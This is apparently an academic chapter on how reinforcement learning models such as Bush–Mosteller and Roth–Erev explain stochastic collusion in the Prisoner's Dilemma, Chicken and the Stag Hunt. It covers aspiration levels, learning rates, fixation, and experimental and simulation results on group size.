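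Coordination complexity explains why, since an exchange of approval needs only two people to make the right move together, while the common good needs many. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, and each pair can find a satisfying exchange long before the group finds a satisfying level of contribution. Once two friends have settled into approving of each other whether or not they contribute, they no longer withhold approval when one of them stops contributing. Rational members are also at risk, because they may give up some of the common good to protect their friendships when the common task is uncertain.

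### Did learning make the difference?

Oliver and Marwell assessed how other scholars had used their theory, and Macy was one of the few they thought had developed it. They called his work a major advance. They cared less about whether people look forward or backward than about two other features of the work. One was that choices are probabilistic, so several people happening to do the same thing at once can decide the outcome. The other was the unpleasant baseline, which they thought captured how strongly dissatisfaction with the status quo motivates people.

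Oliver and Marwell mainly objected that Macy hadn't compared learners with rational actors under the same production function. Macy also didn't report where on the S-shaped curve the groups ended up. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the result came from learning and how much from the shape of the curve. Oliver and Marwell thought this problem was even worse where Macy compared his results for groups with unequal members to their own.

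The ten-person example suggests that they were right to ask. Rational members who decide separately in a single round contribute nothing, while learners can settle into a pattern with six or more contributors. But if an organiser offered a contract that took effect only if all ten signed, rational members would sign, because each would get 6.9 instead of 0.1. As a group, they would then do better than learners who settle at six contributors. Oliver and Marwell's own models often included organisers and contracts of this kind. Whether learners outperform rational members therefore depends heavily on whether the rational members can make deals.

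### Learning to cooperate without awareness

The closest laboratory test of learning in groups is the minimal social situation, a game that the psychologist Joseph Sidowski and colleagues introduced in the 1950s. Each player's payoff depends only on what someone else chooses, and in the strict version nobody knows that anyone else is involved. In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* (2010), Colman, Pulford and colleagues studied the game in groups arranged in a ring. Cooperating gave the next player a reward, and defecting gave that player nothing.

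Suppose everyone follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a choice after a reward and switching after none. A pair then cooperates by the third round, just as in Rapoport and Chammah's chain. Three players in a ring reach cooperation only if they all make the same first move, which has a probability of 1 in 4. If one of the three defects in the first round, two defect in the second, and the two defections then keep moving around the ring forever. Any group whose size is a power of two, such as four, always reaches cooperation. Six players reach it from only 4 of their 64 possible starting patterns.

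Colman and colleagues tested these predictions with 85 students, split into ten pairs, five groups of three, five groups of four and five groups of six. Each student made 200 choices between two keys on a computer and received 5 pence or nothing after each choice. None guessed that other people were affecting their payoffs. The table shows the share of cooperative choices.

| Group size | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Rounds 101–150 | Rounds 151–200 |
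|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Only the pairs learned, with a time-series analysis finding a significant upward trend for them and none for the larger groups. A less sensitive test of the pairs' improvement narrowly missed significance. The somewhat higher figures for groups of six are due in large part to one unusually cooperative group.

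The failure of the four-player groups is surprising because the rule predicts that they should succeed quickly. Colman and colleagues could reproduce it by simulating players who make mistakes. In their best-fitting simulation, players initially broke the rule 20 percent of the time after a reward and 50 percent of the time after no reward, which meant that they chose at random when unrewarded. Both error rates halved every 200 rounds. Cooperation still rose from 0.54 to 0.67 in the simulated pairs, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 in the groups of four. If one member of a cooperating pair slips, the pair needs two more rounds to recover. A group of four can need up to four rounds, and another slip is likely to interrupt the recovery.

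Three more experiments tested ways to make the task easier. Telling 45 sixth-form students that their computers were linked didn't help. In another experiment, players could talk after every ten rounds and learned after round 30 that they were affecting each other. Cooperation among pairs rose to 80 percent by the last ten of 50 rounds. In groups of three it jumped from 43 to 76 percent, mainly because two of the five groups seem to have worked out the answer. Groups of four stayed near chance. Colman and colleagues then raised the stakes to a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence per round, but neither groups of three nor groups of four clearly improved.

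Since a player's own choice never affects their own payoff in this game, nobody is tempted to defect. The groups failed only because they couldn't coordinate, which is good evidence that coordination becomes much harder with more than two players. But the study doesn't test Macy's critical mass, because one wrong move in the ring can spoil the feedback for everybody, while a group can still produce a threshold good when some members do nothing. There were also only five groups of each larger size.

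People in groups seem to react to good and bad results roughly as the learning models assume. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026) had people play a repeated four-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation protected the group against random damage. After damage, defectors were more likely to start cooperating and cooperators were more likely to stop. When no damage occurred, both tended to repeat their previous choice. Cooperation was higher and more stable when it reduced the chance of damage than when it reduced the size of the damage.

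### Group size among newer learners

Later simulations of reinforcement learners confirm that the effect of group size depends on how the payoffs and the learners work. In the standard public goods game, n players contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally. A player gets back only r ÷ n of each unit they contribute, so contributing becomes less attractive as the group grows if r stays fixed. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two abrupt changes in learners' behavior as r ÷ n varies, one between no and moderate cooperation and the other between moderate and high cooperation.

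*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares artificial learners that dislike unequal rewards. In Clean Up, a game in which agents collect apples, learners that could see everyone's true rewards produced 820 apples in groups of three but only 345 in groups of seven. A larger group gave each learner more chances to earn less than someone else. Learners that looked ahead and estimated the others' rewards from their own experience did much better in larger groups, though they too collapsed in one game with nine agents.

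Cooperation declines most steeply with group size when a single defector can deny everyone the good. Meylahn (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, placed 50 agents on a circle and had each play with its nearest neighbours. The good appeared only if every player in a game contributed. Agents estimated from experience how likely others were to contribute and then chose the move with the higher expected payoff, so they calculated more than Macy's learners did. With three players per game, all 500 runs ended with everyone contributing permanently. With five players, 50.8 percent of runs ended this way, and with seven, none did.

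An agent that expects each of the others to contribute with probability 0.5 contributes with probability 0.71 in a three-player game, 0.5 in a five-player game and 0.35 in a seven-player game. Expectations therefore rise with experience in small games, where agents contribute more often than they expect others to, and fall in large games, where they contribute less often.

On irregular networks, many of Meylahn's runs hadn't settled after ten million rounds. In these runs, the agents trusted each other in sparsely connected regions and distrusted each other in dense ones. Meylahn suggests spreading cooperation by linking small local groups without enlarging the individual games.

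## How aspirations decide the outcome in three dilemmas, 2002

After Macy's group models, which varied how many players had to act together, Macy and Flache (2002) returned to two players in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* and varied their aspiration level, the payoff they needed to be satisfied. They applied the Bush–Mosteller rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, assigning the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 to outcomes in the order that defines each game. Both players in a pair had the same aspiration level and learning rate.

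### The window of aspirations

An outcome can lock in only if each player's payoff is higher than that player's aspiration level. We can therefore find the possible end states of each game by comparing the payoffs with the aspiration level, A.

| Aspiration level | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | mutual cooperation, mutual defection | mutual cooperation, either one-sided defection | mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
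| 1 to 3 | mutual cooperation | mutual cooperation | mutual cooperation |
| 3 to 4 | none | none | mutual cooperation |

In the useful window, players' aspirations are above the maximin, the payoff they can guarantee themselves alone, but no higher than R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The maximin is 1 in all three games, while R is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and 4 in the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing outcome in this window.

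When the aspiration level is above R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, cooperating with each other satisfies neither player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 3.5, a player is satisfied only by exploiting the other, and both players can't do that at once. They never settle, and their chance of cooperating hovers around 43 percent. Each player averages about 1.86 a round, far below the aspiration level.

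When aspirations are below the maximin, players are satisfied with so little that they can also get stuck in worse outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 0.5, they can get stuck in mutual defection, which is easier to enter than mutual cooperation. If only one player defects in a round, both still become more likely to defect. They become more likely to cooperate only after a round in which both cooperate.

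A good start doesn't fully protect such a pair. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated players with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 who each began with a 90 percent chance of cooperating. About 30 percent of the pairs still ended in permanent mutual defection. (Mutual defection also withstands occasional mistakes better than mutual cooperation does at this level.)

Low aspirations have different effects in the other two games. In Chicken, the exploited player gets 1, which satisfies a player with an aspiration level of 0.5, so it keeps cooperating while the other defects. The pair permanently splits into a contributor and a free rider, as in Macy's groups. In the Stag Hunt, the starting point matters a great deal at 0.5, because the expected motion is toward cooperation if both players are more likely than not to cooperate, and toward defection if both are less likely than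 not to.

### Where pairs hover before they escape

Within the window, a pair usually spends some time near a self-correcting equilibrium before locking in. At an aspiration level of 2, the cooperation rate at this equilibrium is 0.37 in Macy and Flache's Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.5 in their Chicken and Stag Hunt games.

The method that gave 0.366 for the Prisoner's Dilemma also explains the other two numbers. Suppose both players cooperate with probability p, and A lies between the two highest and the two lowest payoffs. Setting the expected change to zero gives:

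(A − P)(1 − p)² = [(A − S) + (T − R)]p²

The left side is the upward push from mutual defection, which disappoints both players. The right side is the downward push from mismatches, less the upward push from mutual cooperation. We can rearrange the equation to show greed and fear separately:

(1 − p)² ÷ p² = 1 + [(T − R) + (P − S)] ÷ (A − P)

T − R measures greed and P − S measures fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both equal 1, so when A is 2, the right side is 3 and p is 0.366. In Chicken, greed is 1 but fear is −1, because mutual defection is worse than being exploited. In the Stag Hunt, fear is 1 but greed is −1. Greed and fear cancel in both games, so p is 0.5.

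The cancellation doesn't depend on A, so pairs in Chicken and the Stag Hunt have a balance point at 0.5 for any aspiration level between 1 and 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate at the balance point is 0.14 when A is 1.05 and 0.41 when A is 2.95. Players with higher aspirations therefore cooperate more often while stuck, but this doesn't help them escape.

### Lock-in rates

Macy and Flache measured escape by the lock-in rate, the share of simulation runs that settled on mutual cooperation within 250 rounds. They ran each condition 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.5. In these runs they left out fixation, the tendency of learning to slow after success.

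| Aspiration level | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.83 | no fall from 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 2.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 runs in each condition, sampling error is at most about three percentage points, so chance can't account for the large differences. All three aspiration levels lie inside the window in every game, so a pair could eventually lock into cooperation in all nine conditions, but the time this takes differs between them.

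The stimuli explain most of the pattern. The games use the same four payoffs, so at a given aspiration level a payoff of 3, for example, produces the same stimulus in every game. The games differ in which outcome earns each payoff.

| Payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Stimulus at A = 1.05 | Stimulus at A = 2 | Stimulus at A = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | T | T | R | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
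| 3 | R | R | T | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | P | S | P | −0.02 | −0.5 | −0.66 |
| 0 | S | P | S | −0.36 | −1 | −1 |

At an aspiration level of 2, the two strongest stimuli in the Prisoner's Dilemma both come from mismatches, which is why a mismatch sets a pair back so far. In each of the other two games, one of the two strongest stimuli comes from a matching outcome instead.

In Chicken, mutual defection brings the full punishment instead, so one round of it moves both players at least halfway to certain cooperation, whatever their starting probability. Being exploited is also punished less, reducing the victim's probability of cooperating by a quarter rather than by half.

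In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns the full reward, so each round of it halves the gap between a player's probability of cooperating and 1. In the other two games, each such round closes only a quarter of the gap. The stronger reward matters more than a strong punishment for mutual defection, because a pair heading for lock-in has many rounds of mutual cooperation and few of mutual defection.

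In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair at its self-correcting equilibrium has a just under 2 percent chance of matching in the next round and every round after. The chance is about 6 percent in Chicken and about 15 percent in the Stag Hunt. The games rank in the same order by lock-in rate. Chicken and the Stag Hunt have the same equilibrium, so the average motion alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

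### Why the edges of the window are dangerous

At an aspiration level of 1.05, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma only slightly disappoints the players. Each round removes less than 1 percent of a player's probability of defecting. If mismatches have brought both players down to a 5 percent chance of cooperating, they would need about 75 uninterrupted rounds of mutual defection to return to 50 percent, and another mismatch would set them back. Most pairs that don't lock into cooperation early therefore spend much of the 250 rounds defecting, although neither player is satisfied.

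In Chicken, the exploited player receives the same tiny stimulus. A player who starts out cooperating 95 percent of the time against a constant defector would take about 75 rounds of exploitation to fall to 50 percent, so pairs can stay stuck in one-sided exploitation for a long time. But whenever the exploited player does defect, both players get 0, and each loses 18 percent of its probability of defecting. This makes the exploiter more likely to cooperate, which helps explain why 83 percent of pairs still locked in.

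The Stag Hunt result is harder to explain. At an aspiration level of 1.05, mutual defection barely disappoints these players either, so some unlucky pairs should take a long time to recover. But mutual cooperation still earns the full reward, and a mismatch lowers the exploiter's probability of cooperating by a third, compared with half in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the victim's by 18 percent. As a result, the average drift away from cooperation almost vanishes. It is still surprising that the lock-in rate didn't fall at all, since one would expect at least a few pairs not to have locked in after 250 rounds.

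With an aspiration level of 2.95, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is barely satisfactory, because its payoff of 3 exceeds the aspiration level by only 0.05. Even if two players who each started with a 50 percent probability of cooperating did so in every round, they would need about 460 rounds to reach 99 percent, and the simulations lasted only 250. In practice, a defection would interrupt them long before that. In Stag Hunt, players with the same aspiration level earn 4 from mutual cooperation, which still gives a stimulus of 0.36.

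Greed does the most damage when aspirations are high, because it makes mutual cooperation only the second-best outcome. When aspirations were at the low edge, greed alone lowered the lock-in rate in Chicken, but fear alone did not lower it in the Stag Hunt. Greed and fear together lowered it much more than greed alone.

Other payoffs in the same order could give different results. If T in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 10 instead of 4, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, with an aspiration of 2 still inside the window. But the stimulus from mutual cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the cooperation rate at the self-correcting equilibrium from 0.366 to 0.25. The lock-in rates therefore describe three particular games, and with other payoffs, players could find it harder to lock in to cooperation in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

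### When aspirations follow experience

So far the players' aspirations have stayed fixed. Macy and Flache also tested a version of Simon's idea that aspirations rise and fall with experience. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, write the rule as:

new A = (1 − h)A + h × payoff

The number h, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly aspirations follow recent payoffs. At h = 0 they never change, and at h = 1 the aspiration level equals the last payoff.

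Macy and Flache found that letting aspirations adapt to experience harmed cooperation, even though it could bring unrealistic aspirations into the window. Players who cooperate for a while come to expect a payoff of 3, which then stops reinforcing what they do. Players who defect for a while come to expect 1, which then stops bothering them. Experience thus pushes aspirations toward the edge of the window that matches the payoff the pair is already getting.

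Even moderate drift can severely damage cooperation. Take two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a learning rate of 0.5, an initial aspiration level of 2 and an even chance of cooperating at the start. Suppose they happen to cooperate in every round. With fixed aspirations, each player's probability of cooperating reaches 0.97 after ten rounds and continues toward 1. With h = 0.1, it reaches only 0.90 after ten rounds, and the aspiration level rises to 2.65. The remaining reinforcement is so weak that the probability never passes about 0.94, however long the streak lasts, so the self-reinforcing equilibrium no longer exists. At that level, one player defects while the other cooperates in about one round in ten, which soon ends the streak.

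Drift in aspirations does less harm to a pair that is still stuck. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if both players cooperate with probability p, each earns 1 + 2p on average. If aspirations slowly settle at this average, the balance point moves from 0.366 to exactly one third, and the aspiration level falls from 2 to 1.67.

Masuda and Nakamura reran the drifting version of Macy and Flache's model for 1,000 rounds, with a range of values for h and the learning rate. They used slightly different payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0). The players sometimes cooperated, but much less than in a version where they reacted more strongly to each payoff. The two versions differ only in the formula for the stimulus, so drifting aspirations need not lead to so little cooperation.

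### Stronger reactions

In Masuda and Nakamura's version, the stimulus is:

s = tanh[β × (payoff − A)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps s between −1 and 1, and β sets how steep the curve is. When β is large, almost any payoff above the aspiration level produces a stimulus close to 1, and almost any payoff below it produces one close to −1. There is no learning rate to reduce the effect. When β is 3, a player with A = 2.25 and an even chance of cooperating who earns 3 from mutual cooperation becomes 99 percent likely to cooperate again. Macy and Flache's formula would raise the probability to only 64 percent, even at the maximum learning rate of 1.

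The difference is clearest when one player exploits the other in the first round. Suppose that both aspiration levels start at 2.25 and h is 0.3. After the first round, the exploiter's aspiration level has risen to 3.08 and the victim's has fallen to 1.58. With β = 3, both players are almost certain to defect in the second round. The payoff of 1 from mutual defection disappoints them both, and the chance that they both cooperate in the third round is about 94 percent. With Macy and Flache's stimulus and a learning rate of 1, the chance after the same two rounds is only 16 percent, because the victim is mildly disappointed and a mild disappointment has little effect under their formula.

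This recovery fails if aspirations move too fast. With h = 1, the victim's aspiration drops to 0 after being exploited, so the next payoff of 1 exceeds it and the victim keeps defecting. The exploiter's aspiration has risen to 5, so the same payoff falls short and the exploiter switches to cooperation, becoming the new victim. The two can keep taking turns, with a round of mutual defection between exploitations. Masuda and Nakamura note that Posch and colleagues proved in 1999 that cooperation is difficult for players who react fully to each payoff and aspire to whatever they earned in the previous round. When aspirations change very slowly, the same kind of player does reach cooperation, provided T is not too large.

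Masuda and Nakamura's simulations connect these two extremes. Cooperation was common when β exceeded about 2.7 and h was small to intermediate. It could become frequent within 100 rounds, and it declined somewhat but persisted when players made a move they had not intended 10 percent of the time.

The simulations also revealed two advantages of drift that are not apparent from Macy and Flache's result. One is that drift can help players cooperate even if their aspirations start outside the range between P and R. When h was below about 0.03, aspirations barely moved within 1,000 rounds, so players cooperated if they started within that range and cooperated little otherwise. With faster drift, the starting level hardly mattered.

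The other advantage is protection against exploitation. Against someone who always defects, a learner with a fixed aspiration level of 2 keeps returning to cooperation, but one with drifting aspirations comes to accept the payoff of 1 and stops cooperating. The same flexibility also leads it to exploit players who always cooperate. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, such learners defected against these players nearly all the time and earned more than 4.5 a round.

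### Why the economists' learners cooperated

Four years before Macy and Flache's paper, the economists Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about drifting aspirations. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* proved that two satisficing players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate most of the time in the long run if their aspirations change slowly enough. A player in this model always repeats its last move if the payoff met its aspiration level, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. A payoff of 3 therefore sustains cooperation when a player aspires to 2.99, whereas it would barely change the probability of cooperating that Macy and Flache's players build up gradually. Aspirations also "tremble", occasionally jumping a little at random. This can disturb a pair that has grown used to mutual defection,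 since a player that suddenly aspires to more than 1 will try something else. The theorem describes the long run, while Macy and Flache's lock-in rates cover only 250 rounds.

The two results are compatible, because the theorem doesn't apply to Macy and Flache's model. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that this line of economic work assumes inertia, a bias toward repeating the most recent move, which Macy and Flache's players lack. A Bush–Mosteller player who cooperated in the last round and was satisfied may still defect in the next one. But Masuda and Nakamura's players also have no separate inertia, and they cooperate under drifting aspirations once their reactions are strong. Cooperation seems to depend most on satisfied players becoming nearly certain to repeat their moves, whether through inertia or strong reinforcement.

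Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, describe an even simpler variant of the economists' rule. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration level, and otherwise picks any action at random. The aspiration level is a weighted average of past payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players' aspirations have fallen to 3 or less when they first cooperate together. Both then stay satisfied and cooperate forever, because their aspirations rise toward the payoff of 3 but never pass it.

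This variant works better when aspirations start high. As they sink, mutual cooperation becomes acceptable to both players well before mutual defection does, which gives the players time to reach cooperation. Players whose aspirations start below 1 may settle for mutual defection at once. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and many possible actions, players using the rule reached efficient outcomes if everyone's initial aspirations were high enough. Crandall and Goodrich added trembles that steer aspirations toward levels that had produced high payoffs, and in most games the outcome then no longer depended on the starting level.

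Another way to limit the harm from drift is to let aspirations change only occasionally. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor describes a model in which players play the game many times with fixed aspirations, then compare these with their average payoff and adjust them. A streak of cooperation therefore keeps its full reinforcing effect until the next adjustment. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, this literature shows that mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome across a broad family of such models, and in some settings the only one.

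These results require two players who stay together. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) studied a large population whose members meet a new partner every period, so a pair that happens to cooperate can't do so again in the next round. Members share one aspiration level, which follows a measure such as the population's average payoff. The more dissatisfied they are, the more likely they are to switch moves. If they are responsive enough, some cooperation survives in the long run, but always among less than half of the population.

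## Learning speed and the power law of learning, 2002

Aspirations determine which outcomes can lock in, but the time a pair takes to lock in also depends on the learning rate, l. Macy and Flache measured their lock-in rates with fast learners (l = 0.5). When they reduced l to 0.05 and kept the aspiration level at 2, none of the three games produced stochastic collusion within 1,000 rounds.

### Why slow learners stay trapped

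Pairs hover around the self-correcting equilibrium before they escape. A lower learning rate leaves that equilibrium where it is but increases the number of consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation needed to escape it. The table shows how many such rounds would take both players from the equilibrium to a 90 percent chance of cooperating.

| Game | Cooperation rate at the self-correcting equilibrium | Rounds needed at l = 0.5 | Rounds needed at l = 0.05 |
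|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.37 | 7 | 73 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 6 | 64 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | 3 | 32 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rounds of mutual defection help as much as rounds of mutual cooperation, so any seven matching rounds in a row are enough for the fast pair. The chance that the next seven rounds all match is about 3.6 percent. The slow pair needs 73 matching rounds in a row, and the chance that the next 73 all match is about one in a quadrillion.

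These odds slightly understate the chances of slow learners, who don't need a perfect run. A mismatch halves a fast learner's probability of cooperating but cuts a slow learner's by only a twentieth, so a slow pair at 0.9 is still at 0.855 after one mismatch. But its gains are small too. At 0.9, each match adds 0.0025 and each mismatch subtracts 0.045, so the pair needs 18 matches for every mismatch to stay there, and it can expect only between four and five. A slow pair that gets this far therefore sinks back gradually, rather than dropping suddenly as a fast pair would.

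A pair of fast learners faces the same ratio of gains to losses, but it escapes because it needs good luck for only a few rounds, and short runs of luck are common. A fair coin lands heads at least twice in three tosses half the time, but at least forty times in sixty tosses less than 1 percent of the time. A slow learner in effect averages over dozens of rounds before its behaviour changes much, so it closely follows the expected motion, which leads back to the trap.

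Izquierdo and colleagues calculated the chance that two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 will cooperate in every round from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2, the chance is about 44 percent when the learning rate l is 0.5 and about 0.03 percent when it is 0.05. They also simulated 1,000 pairs of players. At l = 0.5, nearly all the pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around the self-correcting equilibrium after 2,097,152 rounds.

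Whether stochastic collusion happens within a reasonable time depends heavily on the learning rate, which the Bush–Mosteller model fixes in advance. A player in that model reacts to its thousandth payoff as strongly as to its first, an assumption that other models of learning don't make.

### The Roth–Erev rule

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) proposed a rule in which experience accumulates. Each action has a propensity, a number that starts out positive. When a player takes an action, it adds the payoff to that action's propensity and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of choosing an action is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities.

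Suppose a player has two actions, each with a propensity of 5, and earns 4 from one of them. That action's propensity becomes 9 out of a total of 14, so its probability rises from 50 to 64 percent. If the same player later has propensities of 50 and 50, another payoff of 4 raises the probability only to 54 out of 104, or 52 percent, because the payoff is smaller relative to the accumulated propensities.

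A Bush–Mosteller player keeps no such history. How far it moves depends on its current probability and the latest payoff, not on how it reached that probability. Roth and Erev note that Bush and Mosteller called this property "independence of path".

Roth and Erev designed their rule to track how people behaved in experiments, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The standard equilibrium prediction is that the proposer demands almost everything and the other player accepts. After ten rounds, people's demands were still far from this prediction, and so were those of the simulated learners. Some of the simulated learners began to approach it only after a very long time. In a market game with nine competing buyers, the same rule moved quickly to equilibrium, as people did. Learning that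 slows over time can therefore keep players behaving for a long time in ways they would eventually abandon.

(Roth and Erev also tried a version with gradual forgetting, in which every propensity shrinks by 0.1 percent each round. The total then levels off at about 1,000 times the average payoff, so learning becomes very slow but never stops.)

In the basic rule, every positive payoff reinforces the action that produced it, so two players who both defect and earn 1 each will become more likely to defect again. Stochastic collusion needs some payoffs to discourage actions, so the rule has to measure payoffs against some standard. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, describe a version that subtracts a reference point from each payoff. The reference point serves as an aspiration level, and a payoff below it reduces the propensity of the action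 that produced it.

The next table shows what happens when the standard is an aspiration level and the player adds the stimulus, s, to the propensity of the action it just took. The player starts equally likely to take either of two actions.

| Total of the two propensities | Probability of the same action after a stimulus of 0.5 | Probability of the same action after a stimulus of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
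| 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

Writing W for the total, a satisfying outcome raises the action's probability, p, by:

(1 − p) × s ÷ (W + s)

This is the Bush–Mosteller formula with 1 ÷ (W + s) in place of the learning rate. Each satisfying outcome increases W and each disappointing one decreases it, so a player responds less to new outcomes after a long record of success and more after a long record of failure.

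Subtraction can make a propensity negative, which is a problem because a probability can't be negative. For example, an action with a propensity of 0.3 and a stimulus of −0.5 would end up at −0.2. Erev and colleagues solved this by never letting a propensity fall below 0.0001, but this means that one bad result can almost eliminate an action.

### Practice and success

Psychologists had long known that learning slows down. Roth and Erev trace the "power law of practice" back at least to a 1936 work by Blackburn. Its usual form is:

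T = a × P^(−b)

T is the time a task takes, P is the number of times the person has practised it, and a and b are constants. People improve quickly at first and then more slowly. If a is 100 seconds and b is 0.5, the task takes 100 seconds the first time, 50 the fourth time and 25 the sixteenth.

Flache and Macy (2002), in *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, noticed a "curious but plausible" tendency in the Roth–Erev rule for learning to diminish with success and intensify with failure. They called this the power law of learning. Unlike Blackburn's law, which depends on the number of repetitions, it depends only on their results.

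The two laws are easy to confuse because they make the same prediction whenever most outcomes are satisfying. Repetitions and accumulated rewards then grow together, so learning slows under both laws. Their predictions differ for a player that has been disappointed for 1,000 rounds. Under Blackburn's law, a player with that much practice should change little from then on, but under the power law of learning it should be more changeable than ever. The difference matters in social dilemmas because players in them are often disappointed for a long time.

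Neither regularity follows from the law of effect, which is only the principle that satisfying actions become more likely. *Reinforcement learning and the power law of practice* treats the flattening of learning curves as a separate feature, and contrasts models that have it with a 1997 model by Börgers and Sarin that has only the law of effect.

### A general model

Flache and Macy built a general reinforcement learning model that contains both rules. Its fixation parameter, f, sets how strongly learning slows after success and speeds up after failure. At f = 0 the model is the Bush–Mosteller rule, and at f = 1 it is a smoothed version of the Roth–Erev rule, in which propensities shrink gradually instead of hitting a floor.

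One compact way to build a family with these endpoints is to keep the Bush–Mosteller equations but let the size of the step depend on the total propensity. Let k stand for l|s| ÷ (1 − l|s|), where |s| is the size of the stimulus ignoring its sign. The step is then:

e = k ÷ (k + W^f)

A satisfying outcome raises the probability of the action by (1 − p)e, and a disappointing one lowers it by pe. The propensity of the action not taken stays the same, which determines the new total:

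new W = W × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − new p)

When f = 0, any positive number to the power f is 1, so e = k ÷ (k + 1), which simplifies to l|s|. The player's choice probability then changes by exactly the Bush–Mosteller amount, whatever its history. The player still has propensities, but they affect its behavior only through the current probability.

At f = 1 the step is k ÷ (k + W), so a satisfying outcome adds exactly k to the propensity of the chosen action, however large the total is. This is the Roth–Erev idea of adding a payoff to a running sum. After a disappointment, the action's probability keeps some fraction of its old value, so its propensity never reaches zero.

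When f is between 0 and 1, a player whose total is 1 learns at the same speed as a Bush–Mosteller player with the same l, because 1 to any power is 1. Players with a higher total learn more slowly, and players with a lower total learn faster. We can therefore think of fixation as giving each player a learning rate that changes with its own successes and failures.

### What fixation does to lock-in

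Flache and Macy ran the three games with f = 0.5 and l = 0.5, and the effect of aspirations changed completely.

Fixation lowered the lock-in rate to 0 in all three games when the aspiration level was 1.05, just above what a player can guarantee itself. Without fixation, the rate was 0.14 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.83 in Chicken and 1 in the Stag Hunt. When the aspiration level was 2.95, fixation raised the rate from 0 to 0.997 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and from 0.64 to 0.932 in the Stag Hunt.

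The results at 1.05 follow from the imbalance between rewards and punishments. For modest players, a payoff of 3 or 4 is a large reward, while a payoff of 1 is only a slight punishment. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma starts with a total propensity of 1 and an even chance of either move, one successful exploitation doubles the total to 2 in the compact version of the model, while one round of mutual defection reduces it by less than 1 percent. Totals therefore grow, and each round changes the player's probabilities less. By the time the total reaches 100, a round of mutual cooperation closes only about 5 percent of a player's remaining distance to certain cooperation, compared with 33 percent at the start.

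These players start with a high learning rate but become slow learners, and they get stuck for the same reason slow learners do. This happens even in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation brings the largest payoff and had locked in every time. The strong reward there helps slow the players before they have settled on cooperating.

At an aspiration level of 2.95, players are usually disappointed, and failure speeds up learning. Without fixation, the reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was too small at this level to change much. With fixation, its effect depends on how much propensity the players have left. The table shows how far one round of mutual cooperation moves a player toward certain cooperation, as a share of the remaining distance, again in the compact version with f = 0.5.

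| Total propensity | l = 0.5 | l = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 46% | 8% |
| 0.000001 | 90% | 46% |

Repeated failure lowers a player's total until even a barely satisfying payoff has a large effect. Disappointing payoffs also have a larger effect. At l = 0.5, one round of mutual defection cuts a player's probability of defecting by 98 percent when the total is 0.0001, compared with 33 percent when it is 1. At the lower total, both players almost certainly cooperate in the next round, and the small reward is enough to keep them cooperating.

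Such players behave much like those in Rapoport and Chammah's chain who always switch when dissatisfied and therefore reach cooperation within two rounds. Failure has made each step so large that the random walk takes only a couple of steps instead of many.

With fixation, the Stag Hunt has a slightly lower lock-in rate at this aspiration level than the other two games. This may be because its payoff for mutual cooperation is much more satisfying, so a few lucky rounds can rebuild the players' totals and slow their learning before both are nearly certain to cooperate.

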